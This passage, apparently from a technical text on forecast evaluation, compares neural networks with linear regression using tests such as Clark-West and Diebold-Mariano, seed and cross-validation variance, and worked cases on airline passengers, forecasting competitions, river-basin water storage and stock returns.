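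A significant Clark-West result can be useful for combining forecasts. The average of $f$ is twice the average of $e_1(\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)$, so a positive value means that moving the smaller model's forecast part of the way towards the larger model's would have reduced the error. The best fraction has the same formula as the multiplier $a$ for adding part of a network's correction to a regression. In the GDP example, the published figures imply a fraction of about 0.48, which would have cut the error from 3.89 to about 3.65. This fraction was calculated in hindsight, and a forecaster would have had to choose one from earlier data.

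Linear regression is a special case of a ReLU network, so the raw test can miss useful nonlinear information in the network's forecasts. But Clark and West derived their thresholds for linear models fitted by least squares, and they warn that some of the theory may not extend to nonlinear models. If the baseline is a ridge regression with too strong a penalty, it leaves linear signal in its errors, and a network can pass the test by picking up that signal without finding any curve or interaction.

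### The case for in-sample tests

Some econometricians think out-of-sample tests are overrated. A researcher can use all the data to test whether an input's coefficient is zero, and an ordinary t-test or F-test already allows for the better fit that useless inputs produce by chance. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that when a relationship is significant in sample but not out of sample, the usual reason is that the out-of-sample test has less power to detect it.

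Splitting the data can reduce a test's power considerably. In an invented example with 200 rows, a standardised, normally distributed input has a true coefficient of 0.2 and the noise variance is 1. A one-sided 5 per cent t-test on all the rows detects the relationship about 88 per cent of the time. If the model is fitted on 100 rows and tested on the other 100, the Clark-West test detects it about 60 per cent of the time, and a test of the raw difference in error detects it little more than a quarter of the time.

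In the working-paper version, Inoue and Kilian (2002) also dispute that held-out data protect against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the best. A forecaster can see a model's out-of-sample score and then try again with different inputs. A test on the later years may also miss a relationship that holds for only part of the sample, even when an F-test on the whole sample finds it.

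Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes a related complaint about how researchers use the 1995 test. The test was meant to compare forecasts, such as those from two surveys, whatever their origin. Researchers mostly use it to compare models, by splitting old data and treating the later part as unknown. Diebold argues that there are simpler and more compelling ways to compare models using the full sample.

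These arguments are strongest when the researcher fixed the specification in advance. To show what happens otherwise, Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, simulated 50 observations of pure noise, tried every regression with four inputs from a pool, and recorded how often the best one beat the true model by a set margin. A single regression had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in sample. Out of sample, the best regression reached that rate only when the pool held 20 inputs, which gives 4,845 regressions. With 25 inputs, the in-sample rate was above 70 per cent.

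Out-of-sample tests protect against data mining because a lucky model has to overcome a handicap before it can beat the baseline. Clark and West's correction removes that handicap, and Hansen and Timmermann point out that this weakens the protection. Choosing the split date after seeing the results weakens it further. In simple regressions, they found that such a choice can raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

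The case for in-sample tests is weak when comparing a network with a regression. Training a network is itself a search over transformed inputs, and researchers usually also search over architectures and settings. Inoue and Kilian derive thresholds that allow for data mining, but only for linear models. They note that the number of possible nonlinear models is infinite, which makes their method infeasible. In-sample tests are still better for testing whether one input matters in a regression that the researcher wrote down beforehand.

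### Random seeds and data splits

A standard error across test cases applies to two sets of fitted weights. A claim about networks trained in a certain way also has to allow for the random seed. If the network's average loss in the 60-month example has a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds, and the researcher averages the losses from three runs, the standard error becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{60} + \frac{0.06^2}{3}} = 0.062$$

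and the t-statistic falls from 0.97 to 0.80. With one run it would be 0.63. More runs reduce only the second term, so no number of seeds can make up for having just 60 months.

Comparing two networks takes even more care, because both scores vary with the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates the standard deviation across seeds from five runs. If that standard deviation is 0.002, two single-run scores have to differ by about 0.008 before the gap is significant. Three seeds are seldom enough to detect a small effect. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), one image classifier led another by 0.1 percentage points over three paired seeds, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.62 to 0.82.

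Reporting only the luckiest run makes a model look more accurate than it is. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) list this among three common faults in stock-market forecasting, along with smoothing the test outcomes and leaving out a naive baseline. They write that these faults together can make a forecast that is no better than yesterday's price look 30 to 40 per cent more accurate. Their benchmark reports the spread over 30 runs of each configuration.

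A seed that scores well on one test set may not score well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that Jordan found in 2023 that seeds with better scores on one set of test data did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of about 0.03. For the 2026 paper's own measure, a guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.46, so some seeds had produced networks that really were better.

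Resampling the data often changes results more than changing the seed does. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of variance at a time on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a language model with new seeds caused about twice as much variance as sampling did.

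Runs that share a data split and tuned settings also share some of their luck. If $k$ runs each have variance $V$ and correlate at $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, this never falls below $V/2$, so a thousand such runs give an estimate no more precise than two independent runs would. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this limit when they varied only the starting weights, even on the task where doing so helped most. Also varying the split, the data order and the other random choices gave much better estimates for the same computing time.

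In their simulations, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10 per cent of the time and missed about 75 per cent of meaningful improvements. They recommend running both methods on many random splits and counting how often each wins. An improvement counts if the whole confidence interval for the winning method's share of wins lies above 50 per cent and its upper end exceeds 75 per cent. This rule produced a false winner about 5 per cent of the time and missed about 30 per cent of meaningful improvements.

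### Intervals from cross-validation

Cross-validation gives every row a held-out loss, but these losses are not independent, and confidence intervals that treat them as independent can be too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested such intervals on simulated data with 90 rows and 1,000 inputs, four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10 per cent.

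The losses are dependent because each row is used for both training and testing. The same fitted model predicts every row in a fold, and an unusual row affects the models that predict all the other folds. Both effects usually make the losses vary together, and the ordinary standard error does not account for this. For least squares with 20 inputs, the intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 400 rows.

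Bates and colleagues propose a remedy, also called nested cross-validation, that measures uncertainty instead of choosing settings. It holds out one of ten folds, cross-validates on the other nine, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The squared gap between them reflects the inaccuracy of cross-validation plus chance variation in the held-out fold, so the method subtracts an estimate of the chance variation. It averages the result over all folds and many random splits. In a rerun of the simulation, this reduced the share of misses from 28 to 13 per cent. With the 200 random splits they used, the method takes 20,000 fits, which is feasible for a regression but not for most networks.

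They also prove that, for least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model the researcher has fitted. That suits a comparison of methods. The factor of 1.6 applies to the error of one model, not to the difference between two models' errors, which is in some respects easier to estimate.

### Many comparisons

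If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) compares six models of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars with a random walk, which predicts no change. Only linear regression did significantly better than the random walk, with a p-value of 0.0071. The corrected threshold for six tests is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so the result remains significant, but only narrowly.

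The result is still weak support for using the regression. The p-values match a t distribution with 17 degrees of freedom, so there were probably only 18 forecasts. The regression also gave the latest rate a weight close to one, which nearly reproduces the random walk. Such a model can beat the random walk so consistently that the difference is statistically significant, even though it is too small to matter.

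The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the competing models make similar errors, as variants of one network usually do. Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000 instead resamples the loss differences of all the models together. After removing any real differences, it records the best model's lead in each resample. The researcher then compares the actual lead with the resampled leads. The calculation has to include every model the researcher tried, even the abandoned ones.

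### The noise ceiling

Two models may have similar errors because neither can improve much further. Repeated measurements of the same cases show how much room is left. If two readings $y_a$ and $y_b$ of each case have independent noise with the same variance, half of their average squared difference estimates that variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_{a,i} - y_{b,i})^2, \qquad R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

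Suppose single blood-pressure readings have a variance of 100, and repeat readings have an average squared difference of 60. The noise variance is then 30, and no model can be expected to have an R² above 0.70 when predicting a single reading. If a regression reaches 0.62 and a network 0.64, the network has closed a quarter of the gap between the regression and that ceiling. Averaging four readings per person would cut the noise variance to 7.5 and raise the ceiling to about 0.90, which would make real differences between models easier to detect. Biologists can calibrate their error measures with repeated experiments in much the same way.

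The ceiling may be higher than any model can reach with the available inputs, because it counts every stable difference between people as predictable, including those that no input records. Errors shared across repeat readings, such as those from a badly calibrated cuff, also raise it. An R² clearly above the ceiling suggests leakage, or that the inputs share noise with the test readings. Researchers can't estimate a ceiling this way for share prices or national economies, because each month happens only once.

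## Worked case: forecasting time series

Forecasters can't measure the same month twice, but they can go back to an earlier date, hide everything after it and forecast what came next. Repeating this from several dates is known as rolling-origin evaluation:

1. Choose an origin, the last date whose data the models may use.
2. Fit every model on the data up to the origin, and base any scaling or tuning on those data alone.
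3. Forecast the months that follow and record the errors.
4. Move the origin forward, repeat, and average the errors separately for each number of months ahead.

The monthly totals of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, a standard example in forecasting textbooks, show why forecasts should be compared from more than one forecast origin. The totals grow over the years and peak every summer. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Another naive rule raises that value by the latest annual growth rate, so if December was 20 per cent above the previous December, every forecast goes up by 20 per cent. For 1960, forecast from the end of 1959, the root mean squared error is 51,000 passengers for the seasonal naive forecast and 42,000 for the growth rule. For 1958, when growth nearly stalled, the growth rule does worse, with an error of 26,000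 against 17,000 for the seasonal naive forecast.

### Airline passengers in 1960

Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, fitted a range of models to the first 11 years of this series and tested them on 1960. Their linear regression predicts each month from the values 1, 12 and 13 months earlier, which forecasters call lags. In thousands of passengers, it is

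$$\hat x_t = 3.22 + 0.7824\,x_{t-1} + 1.0720\,x_{t-12} - 0.8394\,x_{t-13}$$

For January 1960, the inputs are 405 (December 1959), 360 (January 1959) and 337 (December 1958). The forecast is 423, and the actual total was 417. Roughly, the regression starts from the latest value and adds the change between the same two months a year earlier.

The networks had one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Because training often stopped at different solutions, Faraway and Chatfield refitted each network at least 50 times from random starting weights and kept the best fit. To forecast several months ahead, they used each forecast as an input for the next. The table converts some of their results to root mean squared errors in thousands of passengers and adds the seasonal naive forecast. The Box-Jenkins model, a standard statistical method, takes logarithms, removes trend and seasonality by subtracting earlier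 values, and estimates two parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training error | 1960, one month ahead | 1960, all from December 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1 to 13, 4 hidden units | 61 | 4.7 | 30.6 | 58.6 |
| Network, lags 1 to 13, 2 hidden units | 31 | 7.8 | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, 4 hidden units | 21 | 8.4 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, 1 hidden unit | 6 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 |
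| Linear regression, lags 1, 12 and 13 | 4 | 10.0 | 20.6 | 16.3 |
| Box-Jenkins | 2 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 |

Among these four networks, a lower training error always goes with a higher forecast error. The network with 61 parameters fits the training data best by a wide margin, but its forecasts for the whole of 1960 are worse than repeating the figures for 1959. Its one-month-ahead forecasts are also worse than those of the growth rule, which has an error of 23.9.

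A plot of two other networks, with lags 1, 2 and 12, suggests how this happens. Going from two hidden units to four lowered the training error from 13.4 to 12.6 but raised the error for all of 1960 from 17 to 75. The larger network's curve bent to fit the middle of the data more closely, which made its predictions too low at high passenger numbers. A growing series soon reaches those numbers, and each forecast that is too low becomes an input to the next one.

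The usual statistical criteria for choosing a model were only partly helpful. The Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of training error, favoured the network with 61 parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, which has a heavier penalty, favoured the network with six parameters. A forecaster could instead have chosen the lags and hidden units by forecasting 1957, 1958 and 1959 in turn, leaving 1960 for the final comparison.

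The one-unit network and the regression have nearly the same errors because they make nearly the same predictions. Faraway and Chatfield plotted the fitted surfaces of several networks and found them nearly linear where most of the data lie. Choosing the right inputs mattered far more than choosing between a network and a regression. A network with lags 1 to 4, which a beginner might try, had an error of 221 for all of 1960 because it had no information about the same month in earlier years. The good lags came from experience with Box-Jenkins models, and Faraway and Chatfield knew of no general way for a network's user to find them.

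Twelve forecasts are too few to rank the last three fitted models in the table, and a Diebold-Mariano test would have little power to distinguish between them. When Faraway and Chatfield moved the forecast origin back six months and tested on the last 18 months, no network's forecasts were as accurate as the Box-Jenkins model's.

### The forecasting competitions

Results on many series give a better idea of how the methods compare. The best-known collections come from competitions organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) used 1,045 monthly series from the third competition, M3. Popular machine-learning methods, including neural networks, were less accurate than eight traditional statistical methods on both error measures and at every horizon, and needed far more computation.

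Machine learning has done better as the M forecasting competitions have grown, according to the review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). In the first competition, with 1,001 series, simple exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight, beat the more complex Box-Jenkins models. The theta method, another fairly simple statistical method, won M3, which had 3,003 series. M4 had 100,000 series. Its winner, Slawek Smyl, used exponential smoothing to track each series' level and seasonality, and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to learn patterns shared by many series. M5 entrants forecast Walmart sales, and the leading entries relied heavily on boosted trees.

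One likely reason for the change is the amount of data per model. A network fitted to one monthly series has perhaps a hundred rows, which is about what Faraway and Chatfield had. The M4 winner's network could learn from thousands of series at once, while the smoothing component needed only a few parameters per series. Pooling series also helps explain the success of boosted trees in M5, where shops sell many products with similar seasonal patterns. Longer series can have the same effect. Faraway and Chatfield note that networks generally did well in an earlier competition at the Santa Fe Institute, where the series had several thousand observations each and were more clearly nonlinear.

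*Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) later found that combinations of deep networks beat most statistical methods even on M3, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, though they needed much more computation.

### One linear layer against Transformers

Much recent research concerns the different task of forecasting hundreds of steps of an hourly or ten-minute series from hundreds of past values. By 2022, researchers had proposed many Transformers for this task. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared these with linear models and reported that the linear models did better on nine real datasets. They argued that a Transformer's attention mechanism ignores the order of its inputs, and that some of the order is lost even when designers add information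 about position.

The basic linear model is an ordinary regression for each future step. With $L$ past values $x$ and $T$ steps to forecast,

$$\hat y = Wx + b$$

where $W$ has $T$ rows and $L$ columns and $b$ has one intercept per step. With 336 past values and 96 steps ahead, the model has 96 × 336 + 96 = 32,352 coefficients. It is simple in form but not small.

Researchers soon proposed improved versions of this model. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) shows which functions each version can represent.

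| Model | What it does to the past values | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Separates a moving average from the remainder and applies a linear layer to each | Exactly what linear regression can |
| FITS | Converts the values to frequencies, applies a linear map and converts back | The same, if it keeps all frequencies and $L$ is at least $T-2$ |
| NLinear | Subtracts the last value and adds it back at the end | Linear regressions whose coefficients sum to 1 for each step |
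| RLinear | Subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and reverses both at the end | The same as NLinear, but with intercepts multiplied by the standard deviation of the past values |

The proof for DLinear takes only a few lines. A moving average is a linear operation, so it equals $Dx$ for some fixed matrix $D$. If $B$ is the weight matrix for the remainder and $C$ the one for the moving average, the forecast without its intercepts is

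$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx = (B - BD + CD)\,x$$

which is a single matrix times $x$. Conversely, setting both $B$ and $C$ equal to $W$ gives $Wx$, so DLinear can reproduce any linear regression and nothing else.

NLinear and RLinear restrict the regression's coefficients to sum to 1, so if every past value rises by 10, the forecast also rises by 10. This is useful when a series moves to a new level after the training period, because an unrestricted regression may pull its forecasts back towards the old level.

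Least squares has no local minima worse than the global one, so models that can represent the same functions should produce the same forecasts. Toner and Darlow confirmed that the trained models learned nearly identical coefficients. Solving for the least-squares solution directly also gave better forecasts than gradient descent in 72 per cent of test settings. Some reported differences between linear forecasters therefore probably came from optimisation error rather than model design.

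### SearchCast

Even with a fixed linear formula, a forecaster can choose how to prepare the data and how strongly to penalise the coefficients. *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?* (Huang, Xu and Darlow, 2026) tuned these choices for ridge regression with a method called SearchCast, which searches over the number of past values, the normalisation, the penalty and ways of augmenting the training data. The tuned regressions outperformed Transformer, feed-forward and convolutional baselines on six of eight standard benchmarks, and earlier linear forecasters in most combinations of dataset and horizon.

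The best amount of history differed greatly between series and did not always grow with the horizon. On one set of temperature readings from electrical transformers, it grew roughly as the horizon to the power 0.46, so doubling the horizon increased it by about 38 per cent. On road traffic and exchange rates, the power was −0.19, so doubling the horizon reduced it by about 12 per cent. Normalising by the most recent part of the history was nearly always better than normalising by all of it. This is a compromise between NLinear, which normalises by only the last value, and RLinear, which uses the whole window.

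SearchCast shows that earlier studies often used weaker linear baselines than they could have. It doesn't show that linear models are best for these forecasts, because a network can also use a different history length or normalisation. Abdelmalak and Schmidt-Thieme (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, found that tuning the length of history for each task can reverse the ranking of models. On the standard benchmarks, this tuning put models that forecast each series from its own past, such as the Transformer PatchTST, back among the best. They attribute much of that success to the benchmarks' simple patterns and weak links between series.

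### Separate or shared parameters

Comparisons between networks are also hard to interpret when they mix local, global and hybrid models. A local model has separate parameters for each series, while a global model uses one set for all of them. A hybrid, such as Smyl's M4 entry, shares most parameters but gives each series a few of its own. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that published comparisons mix these types, often without mentioning it. In one case, they had to read the code to find the series-specific parameters.

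They ran four networks both ways. The results for two of them on the electricity use of 321 customers, forecast 96 hours ahead, show how a comparison can go wrong:

| Model | Mean squared error, hybrid | Mean squared error, global |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |

The iTransformer beats TimeMixer when both models are hybrid and when both are global. But the iTransformer's original design is global and TimeMixer's is hybrid, so a comparison of the two as published would put TimeMixer slightly ahead. Parameters for individual series don't always help. On the road traffic data, all four networks did slightly better without them.

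Moretti and colleagues found that adding or removing inputs such as calendar information changed the results substantially, and that well-configured simple networks matched or beat complicated ones. In some leading models, removing the component meant to link related series left accuracy the same or improved it. They recommend changing one design choice at a time and reporting all the others on a standard form.

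*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), by Brigato and colleagues, covers eight models and 14 datasets. Tuning the models involved training about 5,000 networks. According to Moretti and colleagues' summary, the paper found that no architecture has a significant advantage when the comparison is fair. The earlier version, *There are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), reports that slight changes to the set-up or the error measure are enough to undo the apparent progress of newly published models.

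### Are the standard datasets too easy?

The standard benchmarks contain a lot of electricity use, traffic and weather data, which follow strong daily and weekly cycles. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that linear and classical models can capture most of these patterns, so the benchmarks can't show what a more flexible model might add. They want researchers to replace or extend the datasets with series that have sudden breaks, changing volatility and drifting relationships, and to include strong simple baselines in every study of a deep model. Their criticism also weakens the case for linear models. If the benchmark data suit a linear forecast, a linear model's success on them is little evidence that it would do well on harder series.

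Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters*, tried to measure how much improvement is still possible. They trained five models, one of them DLinear, on each of 940 series, and recorded the lowest of the five errors. To measure a series's complexity $C$, they cut it into overlapping windows of 192 steps (96 past values and 96 to forecast) and calculated the strength of each frequency in each window. $C$ is the total variance of these strengths across windows. A series that repeats the same cycle for ever has a complexity near zero. The fitted relationship was

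$$\text{MSE} \approx e^{0.0053\,C} - 1$$

which gives a mean squared error of about 0.70 for a complexity of 100 and 1.89 for a complexity of 200. The correlation between complexity and the logarithm of the error plus 1 was 0.78, so complexity accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in that logarithm. Three older measures of predictability had no clear relationship with the error.

Nearly all the series in four standard benchmarks had errors below this curve, and Wang and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks have probably reached their limit. This is weak evidence, because the curve runs through the middle of the best errors that five existing models achieved. It therefore describes typical performance, and a series below it may still have room for improvement. The slowing pace of progress is better evidence. On the transformer temperature data, new models reduced the error by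 15 per cent in 2022 but by only 3.5 per cent in 2025. The law also covers only forecasts of a series from its own past, so it doesn't rule out gains from extra inputs such as weather forecasts.

### Water storage in 515 river basins

A study from outside the standard benchmarks shows how much the comparison depends on pooling. In *Rethinking deep learning*, Nie, Kumar and colleagues (2025) predicted the total water stored in and on the land in 515 river basins worldwide. In their main task, they estimated the current month's storage from 12 months of rainfall, temperature, leaf cover and surface soil moisture, without using past storage. They compared linear regression with an LSTM, a recurrent network popular in hydrology, and a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines an LSTM with attention. They tested the models on data from 2016 to 2020.

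A separate regression for each basin did best overall on both versions of the data, one from a land-surface model alone and one that also used satellite observations. The Transformer came closest. On the version with satellite observations, its root mean squared error was slightly lower than the regression's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The winning regression was local, however, with separate coefficients for each basin, while the networks were global models that shared parameters across basins. When Nie and colleagues fitted one regression to all the basins together, it came last, behind both networks. The coefficients of the separate regressions varied widely between basins, so no single set could suit them all. The study shows that 515 small regressions can beat one large network, but not that the relationship is linear everywhere or that networks gain nothing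 from their flexibility.

The regressions also trained on more recent data, from 2003 to 2015, while the networks trained on 2003 to 2012 and used the next three years for validation and early stopping. Water storage in many basins is declining because of human use, so the extra years before the test period could matter. Retraining the networks on all the data up to 2015 with the chosen settings would have made the comparison fairer.

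The separate regressions had almost too many inputs for the data. Each had 48 weather and land inputs, 11 month indicators and a time trend, or 61 coefficients with the intercept, and only about 145 training months. By the least-squares formula for independent rows, this adds about 0.7 times the noise variance to the expected error. With 18 months of history instead of 12, there are 85 coefficients and about 139 rows, and the added error is about 1.6 times the noise variance. Nie and colleagues did find that the longer history made the regressions significantly worse, while the networks hardly changed. A ridge penalty would probably have helped the regressions.

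Nie and colleagues also tested forecasts one to six months ahead. The separate regressions were best up to three months and the Transformer was best beyond that, while the LSTM did worst. They suggest that the Transformer captures delayed, nonlinear effects better. Alternatively, the inputs may lose predictive value at longer horizons, so each regression fits more noise with its 145 rows, while the Transformer learns from all 515 basins.

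### Pretrained forecasting models

Networks have also won comparisons on single tasks. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that Transformers predicted electricity demand better than established methods did, after a search for the best settings on each of three datasets. But the strongest challenge to linear forecasters now comes from pretrained models. Like tabular foundation models, they can predict from a user's data without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

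GIFT-Eval and fev-bench test pretrained models on many kinds of series and compare their errors with those of the seasonal naive forecast. In the results that Amazon published with its model Chronos-2 in October 2025, the leading pretrained models improved on the seasonal naive forecast by much more than Box-Jenkins models or exponential smoothing did. A short monthly series has too few observations to train a network, but a pretrained model has already been trained on trends and seasonal patterns in other series. It therefore avoids much of the variance that made the 61-parameter network's airline forecasts so inaccurate.

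Linear models are still closer to pretrained models than the usual baselines suggest. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* found that a carefully tuned linear regression beat many deep networks on GIFT-Eval, including the iTransformer, as well as the pretrained model Chronos Base. Chronos Base dates from 2024, and later pretrained models score considerably better on the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that linear regression matches the best current models. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, a linear model trained on each dataset, using inputs compressed by a standard technique, was competitive with the best pretrained models at the time.

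Pretrained models can also fail on data unlike their training series. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) tested them on demand for cloud computing services, where simple linear baselines consistently did better. The main linear baseline started as a seasonal naive forecast, and the researchers refitted it with a fixed ridge penalty as new data arrived. It could therefore adapt to each service, while the pretrained models' weights did not change.

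*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a new benchmark for forecasts that have to take account of interventions, found that light tuning raised its regressions' skill by 7 to 9 points. Skill is the percentage reduction in error compared with a naive forecast. The regressions originally predicted each step from the other inputs at that step. They couldn't use past values of the outcome, because most of those would be unknown when forecasting several steps ahead. As part of the tuning, the researchers rebuilt the training rows so that every input dated from before the forecast origin or would be known in advance. The estimated gain is probably a little too high, because they chose the best versions on the test set, and the tuning didn't change any of the benchmark's conclusions.

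A rolling origin doesn't prevent all leakage from pretraining. A model may have trained on the test series itself, or on related series from the same dates. For example, a model trained on one city's electricity demand during a heatwave may have an unfair advantage in forecasting a neighbouring city's demand for that week. GIFT-Eval supplies separate pretraining data, and its leaderboard marks models whose training data overlap with the test sets. This check depends on developers knowing and disclosing what they trained on.

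Overlap between test data and pretraining data can also be a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues extended their complexity measure to compare collections of series, and used it to build an artificial benchmark of 100,000 series that differ more from two large pretraining collections than GIFT-Eval does. Artificial series can't contain leaked records, but success on them may not carry over to real demand or sales. The cleanest test is to freeze the pretrained model and the linear baseline's settings, then score both on data recorded after the model's release.

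## Worked case: predicting asset returns

Electricity use and air travel follow strong cycles, but monthly share returns have almost no repeating pattern. A return is the percentage gain or loss on an asset. Researchers usually predict the excess return, the part above the interest on a safe investment such as Treasury bills. Most of its variation comes from news that nobody could have forecast. If investors could easily see that a share was about to rise, they would buy it and the price would rise at once. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that the R² in return prediction rarely exceeds 5 per cent.

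The average past return is hard to beat as a forecast when the signal is so small. The least-squares formula for independent inputs implies that a regression is expected to predict better than the true average only if the number of inputs divided by the number of rows is less than the true R². If 15 inputs truly explain 1 per cent of the variance in monthly returns, the regression needs more than 1,500 months (125 years) of data to meet this condition.

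A tiny R² can still be valuable. Investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return, usually per year. Suppose an asset's excess return averages zero over time, but an investor knows its expected value each month and sizes positions in proportion to it. If those expected values explain 1 per cent of the monthly variance, the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is about √(12 × 0.01), or 0.35. The American share market has had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5.

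### Predictors of the whole market

From the 1980s on, economists found many variables that correlated with later market returns in sample, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested these predictors out of sample in 2008 and found consistently negative R² values. They concluded that the models would not have helped an investor time the market. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and a 2024 update by Goyal and others as evidence that most standard predictors have little forecasting ability out of sample.

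Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, reran a version of this test with 15 monthly predictors in one unpenalised regression. Its out-of-sample R² was −26.6 per cent with 120 months of training data and −96.6 per cent with 60. For independent predictors with no signal, the least-squares formula would give only about −14 and −33 per cent. The real predictors probably did worse because they overlap heavily and drift for years, so a new month often lies outside the range of the training data.

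### Nearly 30,000 individual stocks

Predicting individual stocks gives a network far more rows to learn from. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018; journal version 2020) used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016, along with 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns. The 920 inputs were these characteristics, their products with eight economic series, and industry indicators.

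The first 18 years were for training, the next 12 for validation and the last 30 for testing. Each year they added a year to the training data, moved the 12-year validation period forward and refitted the models. The networks used early stopping, a penalty on large weights and averaging over random seeds. The table gives monthly out-of-sample R² in per cent.

| Method | All stocks | Largest 1,000 stocks |
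|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 920 inputs | −3.46 | −11.28 |
| Least squares, 3 inputs | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Network, 2 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40 | 0.70 |
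| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The worst overfitting came from a linear model. Unpenalised least squares on all the inputs did far worse than predicting zero for every stock, while networks with about 30,000 weights did better than predicting zero. Stocks move together within a month, and the economic series have only one value per month, so the data contain far less independent information than the same number of independent rows would. Even 1,000 stocks a month would give 216,000 rows in the first 18 years. If those rows were independent, estimating 921 coefficients would add only about 0.4 per cent of the noise variance to the error, so the number of rows alone can't explain the regression's failure.

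The regression became useful when its inputs were limited to size, the ratio of book value to market value, and past returns. Adding a penalty also worked, as did compressing the 920 inputs into a few weighted combinations, which is how principal components regression and partial least squares work. A model that allowed each input a curved effect but no interactions had an R² of only 0.19 per cent. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the success of trees and networks mainly to interactions between inputs.

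The networks' lead over the best linear methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Gu and colleagues averaged the loss differences across stocks within each month before applying the Diebold-Mariano test. The three-layer network had a statistic of 2.13 against the three-input regression, 1.37 against partial least squares and 1.19 against principal components regression. None of these reached 2.64, the threshold after their correction for 12 comparisons. The evidence against deeper networks is even weaker. Performance peaked at three layers for monthly returns and four for annual returns, and none of the monthly differences between networks was significant.

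The R² compares each model with a forecast of zero, not with the stock's historical average. A single stock's past average is so noisy that a forecast of zero is much more accurate. Measured against historical averages, the three-input regression's R² rises from 0.16 to 3.74 per cent. The same change of benchmark would raise the R² of least squares on all 920 inputs from −3.46 to about +0.25 per cent, so the worst model in the table would appear to predict returns. For the market as a whole, averaging over many stocks removes much of the noise, so the historical average is a sensible benchmark.

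The small differences in R² led to large differences in simulated profits. Gu and colleagues simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest. When they weighted companies by size, the Sharpe ratio was 1.35 with the network forecasts and 0.61 with the three-input regression. Equal weights raised the ratios to 2.45 and 0.83, but put as much money into tiny, thinly traded companies as into large ones.

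### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

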